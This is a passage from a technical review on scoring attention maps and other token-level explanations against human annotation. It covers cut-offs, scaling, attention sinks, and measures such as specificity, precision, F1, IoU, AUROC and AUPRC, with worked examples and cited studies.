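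Newer coding systems can write out their evidence instead of relying on attention weights, but they still miss relevant passages and include irrelevant ones. *From Documents to Spans* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) scored such evidence against MDACE, using a language model to match passages by meaning. Training on short passages as well as full records raised recall from 65% to 74%. The reported F1 scores imply that precision stayed at about 70%, so the system found more of the evidence while the share of irrelevant passages in its output stayed about the same.

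#### Recent evidence from medical summaries

In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on language-model summaries of patients' records. They reported missing information more often than invented information, and the study suggests that omissions may be the larger threat. But how often an error occurs doesn't show how much harm it does. Invented content is also a poor parallel for over-selection, because an over-selected word is irrelevant but does appear in the text.

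Omissions may be no harder to notice than other errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed draft messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions, and about the same proportion of the factual errors. This gives some reason to doubt the argument that omissions are worse than irrelevant highlights because people can notice and dismiss a highlight but cannot see what is missing.

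Avoiding omissions can also require a lot of extra reading. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shows clinicians the sentences of a medical record that a summary has probably left out by mistake. To catch about 90% of the omissions, it had to show 26–29% of the sentences in two collections of shorter documents and 62–72% in three collections of longer ones. The formula for the share selected helps to explain the difference, if we replace annotated tokens with the sentences that a language model labelled as wrongly omitted. In a collection of hospital discharge records, the system showed 66% of the sentences, while 61% of all sentences were labelled as omissions, and specificity was about 0.74. In a collection of biomedical articles, it showed 72%, but only 44% of all sentences were labelled as omissions and specificity was about 0.43, so over-selection accounted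 for much more of the reading.

The extra reading may still be worthwhile. In a preliminary study of 75 reviews by clinicians, Bedi and colleagues found that the system raised the share of omissions covered from 50% to 79% without lengthening the reviews.

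## How much do the scaling and the cut-off decide the result?

Recall and specificity depend on both the attention map and the rule that selects tokens from it. Lowering the cut-off can only add tokens to the selection, so recall cannot fall and specificity cannot rise. According to *Filtrage et régularisation pour améliorer la plausibilité des poids d’attention*, by Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot, a low cut-off finds many annotated tokens but gives many false positives, while a high one gives few false positives but misses most of the annotated tokens. Two maps that rank the tokens in the same order can still have very different recall and specificity at the same cut-off, because it may select many more tokens from one map than from the other.

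### One dominant token

The cut-off of 0.5 is halfway between the smallest and largest weights, so when the largest weight rises, every other token needs a higher weight to pass. Suppose more training concentrates the attention in the restaurant review on "cold", so that the ten weights become 0.02, 0.13, 0.04, 0.10, 0.03, 0.60, 0.02, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. The halfway point rises from 0.165 to 0.305, and only "cold" is above it. Recall falls from 2/3 to 1/3, and specificity rises from 6/7 to 1.

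The annotated tokens have nevertheless kept their places in the ranking. "Cold" is still first, "rude" is second, and "salty" ties with "us" for fifth. Other cut-offs give these results:

| Cut-off after scaling | Original map: recall | Original map: specificity | Sharper map: recall | Sharper map: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
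| 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

The sharper map has the same recall and specificity at a cut-off of 0.10 as the original has at 0.50. A researcher who looked only at 0.50 would be right that training had narrowed the map, but wrong to conclude that this made it worse at separating annotated tokens from the rest.

The largest weight, M, also limits how many tokens a map can select. The other weights sum to 1 − M, and each must exceed M/2 to pass the cut-off, so fewer than 2(1 − M)/M other tokens can pass. If M is 0.3, at most four others pass, for five in total. In a 50-word Yelp-HAT review with ten annotated words, recall then cannot exceed 0.5, however well the map ranks the words. Once M reaches two thirds, the map selects exactly one token.

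Maps this sharp occur in practice. In their French study, Nguyen and colleagues added a training penalty on entropy, a measure of how widely the attention is spread. At its strongest, the penalty cut the average entropy from 1.93 to 0.0004, equivalent to narrowing an even spread over about seven tokens to a single token. The ranking also got worse at that strength, so real training can change sharpness and ranking together, and recall and specificity at one cut-off cannot separate the two effects.

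### Nearly flat maps

Min-max scaling has the opposite effect on a map whose weights are almost equal, because it stretches tiny differences over the whole range from 0 to 1. Suppose the weights in the review are 0.101, 0.099, 0.102, 0.098, 0.101, 0.099, 0.102, 0.098, 0.101 and 0.099. The halfway point is 0.100, so the map selects "The", "waiter", "us", "and" and "soup". Recall is 0 and specificity is 2/7. Swapping 0.101 with 0.099 and 0.102 with 0.098 makes the map select the other five tokens, which raises recall to 1 and specificity to 5/7. No weight has changed by more than 0.004, and both maps weight the words almost equally.

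Min-max scaling fails on an exactly flat map, so the experimenter needs a separate rule for that case, and the rule decides both rates. If the map counts as selecting everything, recall is 1 and specificity is 0. If it counts as selecting nothing, the values are reversed. Rounding errors can hide this problem. If two weights that should be equal differ in their last stored digit, the software will scale the map without reporting an error and select tokens based on that digit.

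Flat maps are common enough to matter. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) found attention heads in BERT that typically gave no word more than 10% of their attention. In the last layer, attention from the marker at the start of the input had an average entropy of 3.89, the same as if it were spread evenly over about 49 tokens. The segments were up to 128 tokens long. Nguyen and colleagues also note that stacking more recurrent layers under the attention layer tends to flatten the map.

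One unusually low weight can have a similar effect. *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) documents this in maps that score the regions of an image. A small patch with very low values raises the scaled values everywhere else, so the background passes the cut-off. In the restaurant review, if the full stop had a weight of 0.055 and the other nine tokens had 0.105 each, all nine would pass the cut-off.

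The image researchers got better results by dividing each value by the largest one, without first subtracting the smallest. For attention weights, this simpler scaling would at least make flat maps easy to recognize. Every token in the three nearly flat maps above would pass a cut-off of 0.5, giving a recall of 1 and a specificity of 0, and a completely flat map would no longer cause an error. The scaling would barely reduce the effect of a dominant token, because the weight a token needs to pass the cut-off in the sharper map would only fall from 0.305 to 0.300.

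### When one position absorbs the attention

In transformers, the dominant token is often one that carries little meaning. Clark and colleagues found that over half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 went to the separator, a marker added to the end of each text. Most of their inputs had 128 tokens, two of them separators, so an even spread would have given the two together less than 2%. Later language models attend most to the first token, which received 52% of all attention in *From Attention to Activation* (2024).

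Researchers call this an attention sink. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, reviewed more than 200 studies and found the pattern in most kinds of transformer, including those that process images. A widely discussed explanation is that softmax forces a head's weights to sum to one, even when nothing in the text is relevant to that head. Training then leads the head to put the weight where it has little effect on the output. Clark and colleagues support this with a test on BERT, in which changing the attention to the separator hardly affects the output from the layer where that attention becomes high. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token contributes a much smaller vector than other tokens do, so even a large weight on it adds little to the sum.

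A sink affects recall and specificity because it sets the top of the scale. Removing special markers from the map before scaling, which an experimenter should do anyway, solves the problem only if the sink is a marker. According to *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), a model whose training did not always put a start marker first uses whatever token comes first as its sink. If the training did always put one there, deleting it from the input removes the sink but also lowers the model's performance, so the experimenter should leave the marker in the input and drop it only from the map.

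Suppose the sink in the restaurant review is the word "The", with a weight of 0.52, and the other nine tokens share the remaining 0.48 in their original proportions. "Cold" now has 0.15 and "rude" has 0.11, both below the halfway point of about 0.27, so the map selects only "The" and recall is 0. Specificity is still 6/7 because one false positive has replaced another. Dropping the first word from every map would fix the problem in this review, but it would also discard a word that annotators sometimes mark, as they might in "Terrible service".

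Punctuation can play the same role. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) examined the weights from the start marker in the output layer after BERT had been trained on particular tasks. The separator received the highest weight on most tasks, and punctuation did on the other three. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* treats these weights as the model's rationale, though the training in that study also pushes them towards the annotated tokens.

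Another remedy is to multiply each weight by the size of the vector it applies to, since a large weight on a tiny vector contributes little. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) describes work by Kobayashi and colleagues in which this reduced the apparent attention to special tokens. The result is no longer a plain attention map, and a paper that uses it should say so.

Sinks also make it harder to compare architectures. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu and colleagues added a learned gate that can shrink a head's output, so the head no longer has to place attention on a token where it does little harm. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that the gate cut average attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% in a model with 15 billion parameters. If the first token stayed in the map and had the largest weight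 in both models, another token would need about 23% of the attention to pass a cut-off of 0.5 without the gate, but only about 2.4% with it. Any difference in recall could then come from the gate rather than from which words receive the most attention in each model.

### Can the cut-off change which method wins?

Image researchers have studied this question more closely than text researchers. They train a network on image labels alone, take a map of the regions that support the label, scale it, apply a cut-off and draw a box around what remains. By 2019, published accuracy on a set of bird photographs had risen from 49.4% for the original method to 62.3%. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, suspected that much of the gain came from the cut-off. Some papers had fixed it at 0.2, others had tuned it, and one described a different scaling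 method from the one in its code.

Choe and colleagues then gave every method the same amount of annotated data for tuning and used scores that did not depend on a fixed cut-off. The five later methods they tested in full scored between 0.5 and 3.7 points below the original method, averaged over three data sets and three architectures. The fixed cut-off had helped make several years of work look like progress, but it may not account for the whole reversal, because the new protocol also equalised the other tuning.

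There is less evidence from text, but it is similar. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (Qureshi, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared attention with three other explanation methods, selecting tokens either by a fixed number or by a cut-off. One of these methods, LIME, hides words and observes the effect on the output. On posts that mix Hindi and English, LIME was well ahead when each method selected a fixed number of tokens. Its overlap with the annotation (shared tokens divided by all tokens in either selection) was 0.27, and no other method exceeded 0.14. With a cut-off, LIME lost this lead, scoring 0.11 while attention scored 0.12.

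That result needs caution because LIME stayed ahead on F1 under both rules, and the paper's appendix contradicts the main table by stating that attention had the highest overlap on both data sets. On the English posts of HateXplain, attention led under both rules, with an overlap of 0.33 and 0.38 against at most 0.28 for the others, so a large enough difference between methods can remain when the rule changes. Small differences often disappear. For example, the method proposed in *Learning to Explain* has the best F1 on all three of its data sets, but on two of them it falls slightly behind some older methods on AUROC, which needs no cut-off.

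### Other ways to select tokens

The table below shows recall and specificity, in that order, for five rules applied to the original map, the sharper map and the map with "The" as a sink.

| Rule | Original | Sharper | "The" as sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 after min-max scaling | 0.67, 0.86 | 0.33, 1.00 | 0.00, 0.86 |
| Raw weight above 0.2 | 0.67, 1.00 | 0.33, 1.00 | 0.00, 0.86 |
| More than one standard deviation above the mean | 0.67, 1.00 | 0.33, 1.00 | 0.00, 0.86 |
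| Top 3 tokens | 0.67, 0.86 | 0.67, 0.86 | 0.67, 0.86 |
| Top 20% of tokens | 0.67, 1.00 | 0.67, 1.00 | 0.33, 0.86 |

#### Cut-offs on the weights

With a fixed raw cut-off of 0.1, a map can select at most nine tokens, however long the text is. In a 200-word Yelp-HAT review with 25 annotated words, that limits recall to 0.36, while specificity is almost certain to be high. Recall would therefore be lower for long texts than for short ones, even if the maps ranked words equally well in both.

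In *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) set the cut-off separately for each input, selecting tokens that scored more than one standard deviation above that input's average, or two to keep only the most prominent. This adjusts for length, since the average weight shrinks as the text grows. However, a dominant token still distorts the cut-off by inflating the standard deviation. In the sharper map, the cut-off rises from about 0.19 to 0.27 and "rude" is no longer selected, as also happens under min-max scaling.

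#### The same number or share of tokens

Taking the top k tokens makes the result depend only on their ranking, so the original and sharper maps get identical rates. A sink takes up one of the k places instead of displacing the whole selection. However, a fixed k suits some texts better than others. With k = 5, recall cannot exceed 0.5 in a review with ten annotated words, and a post with only two annotated words must have at least three false positives.

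The cut-off also needs a rule for breaking ties. In the original map, "us" and "salty" are tied for fifth place. Picking "salty" gives a recall of 1 and a specificity of 0.71, while picking "us" gives 0.67 and 0.57. Nearly flat maps have the same problem with more tokens, because the top k may score barely higher than the rest.

If the cut-off selects a fixed share of the words, such as the top 20%, the number selected grows with the length of the text. But annotators may not mark a fixed share, and in Yelp-HAT they marked a smaller share of the words in longer reviews. In a 200-word review, the top 20% is 40 words, but annotators marked 25 to 27, so even a ranking that put every annotated word first would have a specificity of about 0.92.

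Matching the annotators' count avoids this mismatch. If annotators marked three words in a review, the experimenter takes the map's top three, and a perfect ranking scores 1 on both rates. This tests only the ranking, but it uses a count that nobody would have for a new text. It also cannot detect a map that selects too much or too little, because the annotation sets how many words are selected. Using the average count for the whole data set, as DeYoung and colleagues did in their faithfulness tests, takes less information from the annotation, but individual texts will again get too many or too few tokens.

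An experimenter can also make every method select the same number of tokens. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, compared explanations that score single tokens with others that score pairs of tokens or pairs of phrases, so the top item could contain one token, two tokens or many. They counted the tokens that the phrase-based explanation used in each text and made the other methods select that many. They also compared each method with a random selection of similar size.

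#### A cut-off tuned for each model

Another option is to choose each model's cut-off on annotated texts not used in the final test. The experimenter has to choose a measure to maximise, such as Youden's index. At a cut-off of 0.5, the original map has an index of 0.52 and the sharper map 0.33. At the best cut-off for each, such as 0.6 for the original and 0.2 for the sharper map, both have an index of 0.67.

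Choosing the cut-off on the test texts would inflate every model's score. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) makes this criticism of Choe and colleagues' evaluation, which reports box accuracy at the cut-off that works best on the annotated images. There may not be enough data to set some aside for tuning. Nguyen and colleagues divided their Yelp-HAT reviews into 2,436 for training and 1,046 for validation, with no separate test set, so tuning a cut-off there would require another split.

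Tuning also produces only one cut-off for all of a model's maps, however much data is available. If some maps are flat and others have a dominant token, no single value will suit both.

### What to report

The safest way to compare models is to select the same number of tokens from each model's map of a text and to fix that number before looking at the results. Differences in recall and specificity then come from how the models rank the tokens, not from how sharp their maps are. One size may happen to suit one model, so the experimenter should repeat the comparison at several sizes. DeYoung and colleagues used 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens in deletion tests. These shares would work for long texts, though 1% of a short review is less than one word. A random selection of the same number of tokens gives a baseline at each size.

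A fixed cut-off can also make sense when a study tests an explanation that people will see. If software highlights every word above 0.5 after scaling, readers will see one word from the sharper map and three from the original, and that difference may affect how convincing they find the explanation. Selecting three words from each map would hide the difference. Such a study should therefore test the rule that the software uses and report the result as a finding about the map and the rule together.

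In either case, the paper should state the share of tokens selected. Muscato and colleagues report this figure alongside their agreement scores. The average largest weight or the entropy would also help, as would the number of flat maps and how the experimenter handled them. For the two main versions of the restaurant review, the paper would then report identical rates for the top three tokens, different rates at a cut-off of 0.5, and largest weights of 0.30 and 0.60. A reader could tell from these figures that the map had become sharper but no worse at ranking the annotated words.

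## What does the rarity of annotated tokens do to specificity, and what do other measures add?

Specificity can stay high when most of the selected tokens are wrong, because most tokens in a text are unannotated. For example, a 200-word Yelp-HAT review might have 25 annotated words. If a map selects 25 words and only 5 of them are annotated, the other 20 are false positives. Its specificity is still 0.89, because it leaves out 155 of the 175 unannotated words.

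The problem is worse in long documents. Evidence Inference, one of the collections in ERASER, contains articles about clinical trials. DeYoung and colleagues report that the articles average about 4,760 tokens and that annotators marked 1.3% of the text, or about 64 tokens per article. A map that selected all 64 annotated tokens and 235 others would have perfect recall and a specificity of 0.95, but only about a fifth of the tokens it selected would be annotated.

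### Precision from recall and specificity

Precision, the share of selected tokens that are annotated, follows from the formula for the share of the text that a map selects. The first term of that formula, π × recall, covers the true positives, so precision is this term divided by the whole sum:

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π)(1 − specificity))

Suppose recall is 0.7 and specificity is 0.8. If 18% of tokens are annotated, as in e-SNLI, precision is 0.126 / (0.126 + 0.164), or 0.43. If only 5% are annotated, precision falls to 0.035 / (0.035 + 0.190), or 0.16.

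The same relation in terms of odds shows how high specificity has to be:

precision / (1 − precision) = π / (1 − π) × recall / (1 − specificity)

The last fraction, 3.5 in this example, is how many times more likely the map is to select an annotated token than an unannotated one. It has to reach (1 − π)/π for half of the selected tokens to be annotated, which is 4.6 when π is 18% and 19 when π is 5%. With recall at 0.7, that takes a specificity of about 0.85 in the first case and 0.96 in the second. Small differences near the top of the scale therefore matter a lot. For example, raising specificity from 0.96 to 0.98 halves the number of false positives.

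### Comparing different corpora

The formulas for recall and specificity do not include the share of tokens that are annotated, which is an advantage when comparing corpora. In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) give an example with two sets of 20 items, where recall and specificity are 0.6 on both. Precision is 0.6 on the set with 10 positive items and 0.33 on the set with 5. They take the lower figure as a sign of poor performance that recall and specificity do not show. But the classifier separates the two classes equally well in both sets, so the fall in precision would mislead a researcher who wants to know whether a method works better on one corpus than on another.

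The comparison is fair if the corpora differ only in their mix of annotated and unannotated tokens, and each kind tends to get similar scores in both. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of changing the mix in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, using a model that predicts which parts of an antibody bind to its target. When they added or removed negative examples at random, the area under the curve of recall against false positive rate (AUROC) stayed the same on average. When they added copies of the lowest-scoring negative example, AUROC rose, although the model had not improved. Specificity at a fixed cut-off would rise too. Both measures are likewise higher for a corpus with many unannotated full stops that get low attention scores.

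The condition often fails for attention maps because weights and their rescaled values depend on the length of the text, and annotators who mark few words probably choose the most obvious ones. In ERASER's validation set of film reviews, the original annotation covers 7% of the text. DeYoung and colleagues collected new annotation of all the evidence in 50 reviews, and it covers 19%. If the extra words are less obvious, a map will find a smaller share of them, so its recall will fall even though the map hasn't changed. Its precision will stay the same or rise if the new annotation keeps every old mark, because the extra marks can only turn false positives into true positives.

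A researcher can check the condition by comparing the distributions of rescaled weights in the two corpora, separately for annotated and unannotated tokens. If the distributions are similar, precision is also comparable when the formula uses the same π for both corpora.

### Other measures at a single cut-off

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays low if either one is low. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of tokens that the map and the annotators both chose, divided by the number that either chose. In terms of the four counts:

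F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

The map of the ten-token restaurant review selects "rude", "brought" and "cold", while the annotators marked "rude", "cold" and "salty". That gives a precision of 2/3, an F1 of 4/6 and an IoU of 2/4. The table compares this map with other selections from the same review.

| Selected tokens | Recall | Specificity | Precision | F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
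| "rude", "brought", "cold" | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| "cold" | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| All 3 annotated, 3 others | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| All 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.30 |

A map can miss annotated tokens and still have perfect precision, as the map that selects only "cold" does. Its specificity is also perfect. Recall doesn't fall when a map selects extra tokens. F1 and IoU fall with either error but don't show which one occurred. The map with one omission and one addition has the same F1 and IoU as the map with three additions, although the two maps differ in both recall and specificity.

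F1 and IoU also ignore the tokens that the map correctly leaves out, so these tokens can't inflate either score. The padding that raised the review's specificity to 0.99 would leave its F1 at 0.67. But in texts without annotated tokens, such as the normal posts in HateXplain, F1 and IoU can't distinguish a map that selects a few tokens from one that selects many. If one map selects 2 of the 20 tokens in such a post and another selects 15, both have a precision, F1 and IoU of 0, while their specificities are 0.90 and 0.25.

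Like precision, F1 and IoU depend on the share of tokens that are annotated. The next table uses an assumed recall of 0.7 and specificity of 0.8 for four collections. The shares for the first three follow from average lengths in Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*.

| Collection | Annotated share | Precision | F1 | IoU | F1 if everything is selected |
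|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 49% | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| e-SNLI | 19% | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Film reviews | 7% | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Evidence Inference | 1.3% | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

An F1 of 0.6 would be a respectable result on e-SNLI, but on the tweets it would be worse than highlighting every word. Even within one corpus, the share of annotated tokens depends on the counting method. DeYoung and colleagues give 26–27% for e-SNLI, probably because they treat the premise and the hypothesis as separate documents and leave out those without annotation. The π in the precision formula should therefore come from the same texts as the recall and specificity.

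For a single text, F1 and IoU rank maps in the same order, because IoU = F1 / (2 − F1). Averages over several texts can rank methods differently. Suppose method A matches the annotation perfectly on one text and misses it completely on another, while method B has an F1 of 0.6 on both. B has the higher average F1 (0.6 against 0.5), but A has the higher average IoU (0.5 against 0.43).

#### ERASER's matching rule

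ERASER also matches spans by their IoU, which has to be above 0.5. DeYoung and colleagues wanted a looser measure than exact matching because one extra token prevents an exact match but usually doesn't change the meaning. The span F1 combines the share of selected spans that match with the share of annotated spans that match.

In the restaurant review, "rude" and "cold" match exactly, and the span F1 is 0.67, the same as the token F1. If the annotators had marked "cold and salty" as a single span, "cold" would be a third of that span and would no longer count as a match. The span F1 would then be 0.40, against a token F1 of 0.57. The rule can also hide small errors, because "cold and salty soup" would count as a full match despite the extra word.

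Scoring by span instead of by token can reverse the ranking of two models. DeYoung and colleagues trained a network to select words from film reviews, once with human annotation and once without. The version trained without annotation had a higher token F1 (0.32 against 0.29) but a much lower span F1 (0.01 against 0.12). It may have picked scattered words from the right passages, which would raise token F1 but barely raise span F1.

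### Measures over all cut-offs

AUROC and AUPRC summarise how a map ranks the tokens, so they don't require choosing a single cut-off. To compute AUROC, the experimenter lowers the cut-off step by step, plots recall against the false positive rate and measures the area under the curve. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen annotated token has a higher weight than a randomly chosen unannotated one, with ties counting as half. The restaurant review has 3 × 7 = 21 pairs of annotated and unannotated tokens. "Cold" and "rude" each have a higher weight than all 7 unannotated tokens. "Salty" has a higher weight than 4 of them, the same weight as "us" and a lower weight than "brought" and "waiter". AUROC is therefore 18.5/21, or 0.88.

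AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. A common way to calculate it is average precision, which averages the precision with the threshold set at each annotated token's weight. In the review, precision is 1 at "cold", 1 at "rude" and 0.5 at "salty", where six tokens meet the threshold. The average is 0.83.

AUROC and AUPRC don't measure how much text a map would select at a given cut-off. The sharper version of this map has the same AUROC (0.88) and AUPRC (0.83), but it selects fewer tokens at a cut-off of 0.5.

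Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, whatever the annotated share. The random baseline for AUPRC is close to the share of positive items, the value Saito and Rehmsmeier give, only in large collections. In a short text, random rankings do better on average, because an annotated token that happens to come first has a precision of 1. For a ten-token text with three annotated tokens, the expected average precision of a random ranking is 0.45, not 0.30. This probably explains part of a gap in ERASER, where random scores have an AUPRC of 0.36 on e-SNLI and 0.59 on CoS-E, a set of multiple-choice questions, even though annotators marked about 27% of the text in each. A paper that reports AUPRC should therefore include a random baseline measured on its own texts.

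Tied weights can also distort AUPRC. In ERASER, attention has an AUPRC of 0.506 on Evidence Inference, while random scores get 0.014 and two other explanation methods, applied to the same network, get at most 0.016. A completely flat map could score about as high as attention. If all tokens tie, the curve has only one real point, with a recall of 1 and a precision of π. If software adds a starting point with a recall of 0 and a precision of 1, and joins the two with a straight line, the area is (1 + π)/2, which is 0.507 when π is 1.34%. Saito and Rehmsmeier warn against straight lines between distant points on these curves for this reason. The near-match doesn't prove that the attention was flat, but it is a good reason to check for ties before trusting the figure. Average precision avoids the problem because it gives a flat map a score of π.

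### Which curve suits rare tokens?

Researchers disagree about which of the two curves to use when positive items are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier argue for the curve of precision against recall. They simulated a classifier on 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative items, then on 1,000 positive and 10,000 negative items. At one cut-off, the classifier found 500 of the positives in both sets, but it also produced 160 false positives in the balanced set and 1,600 in the imbalanced one. The curve of recall against false positive rate was the same for both sets, while precision at that cut-off fell from about 75% to 25%.

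They found a similar pattern when they re-tested five microRNA gene-finding programs on 111 positive and 13,444 negative items. AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.89, which sounds reasonable, but no program had an AUPRC above 0.11. The program with the highest AUROC had about half the AUPRC of another program, so which program ranked first also depended on the measure.

Richardson and colleagues reply that the unchanged curve is correct. In their simulations, positive items made up 1%, 10% or 50% of the data, while the score distribution within each class stayed the same. AUROC stayed constant, but AUPRC changed drastically. Subtracting the random baseline from AUPRC, or dividing by it, did not remove the effect of imbalance, because the size of that effect depends on the classifier. They conclude that AUPRC describes performance on one data set with its particular imbalance, whereas AUROC also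 allows comparisons between data sets.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that rarity is the wrong reason for choosing either measure. They proved that the two can be written in nearly the same form. For tokens, set the cut-off at the weight of each annotated token in turn and average over these cut-offs:

AUROC = 1 − average of (false positive rate)

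AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of (false positive rate / share of tokens selected)

Average precision gives more weight to false positives near the top of the ranking because it divides by the share of tokens selected, which is small when the cut-off is high. Suppose a 20-token text has annotated tokens in places 2, 5, 9 and 15 of the ranking. Moving the one in place 2 up to place 1 raises average precision by 0.125, while moving the one in place 15 up to place 14 raises it by only about 0.005. Either move raises AUROC by 1/64, or about 0.016.

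McDermott and colleagues therefore recommend AUPRC when false positives do serious harm and users look only at the top results, as in a search engine. They recommend AUROC when missed positives do serious harm, or when nobody knows yet how people will use the model. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that recommended AUPRC simply because the data were imbalanced, 167 of them without a citation.

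The two sides agree on the mathematics. AUROC doesn't measure how many of the selected items will be correct, as Saito and Rehmsmeier point out, but those who replied to them are right that this is no defect in a measure of how well a classifier separates the classes. The argument has continued in medicine. In *Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve*, Ventura, Andrade and colleagues (2026) caution that AUROC may not reflect a model's clinical usefulness.

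*The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* (Chicco and Jurman, 2023) proposes MCC as the standard measure. MCC is the correlation between the selection and the annotation at one cut-off, and it uses all four counts. For the restaurant review it is 0.52. But MCC also changes with the share of positive items when recall and specificity are fixed, so it doesn't solve the problem of comparing corpora. In Saito and Rehmsmeier's pair of 20-item sets, it falls from 0.20 to 0.17.

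### Choosing a measure for token annotation

The imbalance is mild in much of the work on attention maps. Annotators marked between about an eighth and a quarter of the tokens in the three main corpora, while the dispute over curves is largely about data in which one item in ten or a hundred is positive. The Evidence Inference dataset is closer to that level of imbalance.

When two maps cover the same texts, π is the same for both, and the choice between AUPRC and AUROC depends on how people will use the explanation. If software highlights only a few words, readers will see only the mistakes at the top of the ranking, which favours AUPRC. If an omission does more harm, as Carton, Mei and Resnick argue for content moderation, the annotated tokens far down the ranking matter more and AUROC is the better choice. Nguyen and colleagues give the small number of highlighted tokens as one reason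 for using AUPRC. That reason isn't enough under McDermott and colleagues' argument, but AUPRC is still defensible for maps that people will read. AUROC is safer for comparisons across corpora, provided that one corpus doesn't simply contain more easy tokens.

Pooling tokens from many texts creates another problem for AUPRC. McDermott and colleagues showed that if positive items are much rarer in one group than in another, the correction that raises AUPRC most tends to be in the group where they are common. Short Yelp-HAT reviews have a higher share of annotated tokens than long ones, so pooled AUPRC might rise more when a method improves on the short ones. The effect is probably small, because the shares differ by less than a factor of two, and McDermott and colleagues' experiments on real data gave mixed results when the difference was small. Atanasova and colleagues avoid the problem by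 computing average precision for each text and then averaging over texts.

Users who care about the top of the ranking can also measure AUROC only up to a false positive rate of 0.1, as Richardson and colleagues suggest. This keeps the result independent of the annotated share, but it doesn't suit short texts. In the ten-token review, a single false positive already gives a rate of 0.14.

### What recent tools and papers report

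Specificity is missing from the standard set of measures. The toolkit in *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) measures plausibility by span F1, token F1 and AUPRC, the same three as ERASER. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024) uses AUC, average precision and recall among the top k tokens. Among the 2026 papers, *Learning to Explain* reports F1 and AUROC, and Qureshi and colleagues report F1 and IoU. AUROC includes specificity at every cut-off but combines the values into one number. Nguyen and colleagues are unusual in reporting specificity as a separate measure, alongside recall and AUPRC.

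The standard measures can leave it unclear whether a method does better than chance. Dhaini and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on film reviews and report AUPRC scores between 0.24 and 0.29. Random scores reached an AUPRC of 0.26 on ERASER's version of the same collection. This comparison is rough because the texts and tokens may not be identical. Without a random baseline in the same table, though, a reader can't tell whether most of the methods did better than chance.

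Where a paper gives precision, recall and the annotated share, a reader can recover specificity by rearranging the precision formula:

specificity = 1 − π × recall × (1 − precision) / (precision × (1 − π))

If 20% of tokens are annotated, a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.6 imply a specificity of 0.85. This figure is approximate when the rates are averaged over texts. Specificity cannot be calculated this way from F1 alone, because many combinations of precision and recall produce the same F1.

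## What have studies of attention maps found?

The longest series of measurements comes from a group in Rennes, France, that worked with recurrent networks. The group published three studies in conference proceedings, in 2021, 2022 and 2023, and online copies of the 2021 and 2023 papers appeared in 2025. The group first measured how well plain attention matched human annotation, then tried to improve the match. Two papers from 2026 address similar questions about transformers.

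### Plain attention

In the 2021 study, Nguyen and colleagues trained a recurrent network on e-SNLI. They tested it on about 3,000 pairs in which the premise entails the hypothesis, and plotted recall against the false positive rate as the cut-off varied.

A second map, built for comparison, came from a simple rule that doesn't use the trained network. The rule scores each word by adding up its similarity in meaning to the words of the other sentence, ignoring stop words such as "the" and "of". This map matched the human annotation better than the attention map did. The network had put much of its attention on determiners and punctuation, while nouns, verbs and adjectives made up 73% of the words people highlighted in the test set. Determiners made up another 8%, so attention to them is not always a mistake.

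One weakness of the rule is that it gives the highest similarity to words that appear in both sentences, which the e-SNLI instructions asked annotators to skip. Its scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the annotation over all words, but the correlation was not significant for many individual sentences. The lack of significance is weak evidence against the rule, because a test on ten words can detect only a very strong correlation.

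The 2021 paper concludes that attention between recurrent encoders has very low plausibility. The 2022 study, which also included contradictions, reported an AUROC of 0.648 for plain attention, against 0.5 for random weights. The match is poor, but the weights contain some information about what people mark.

### Masking words by part of speech

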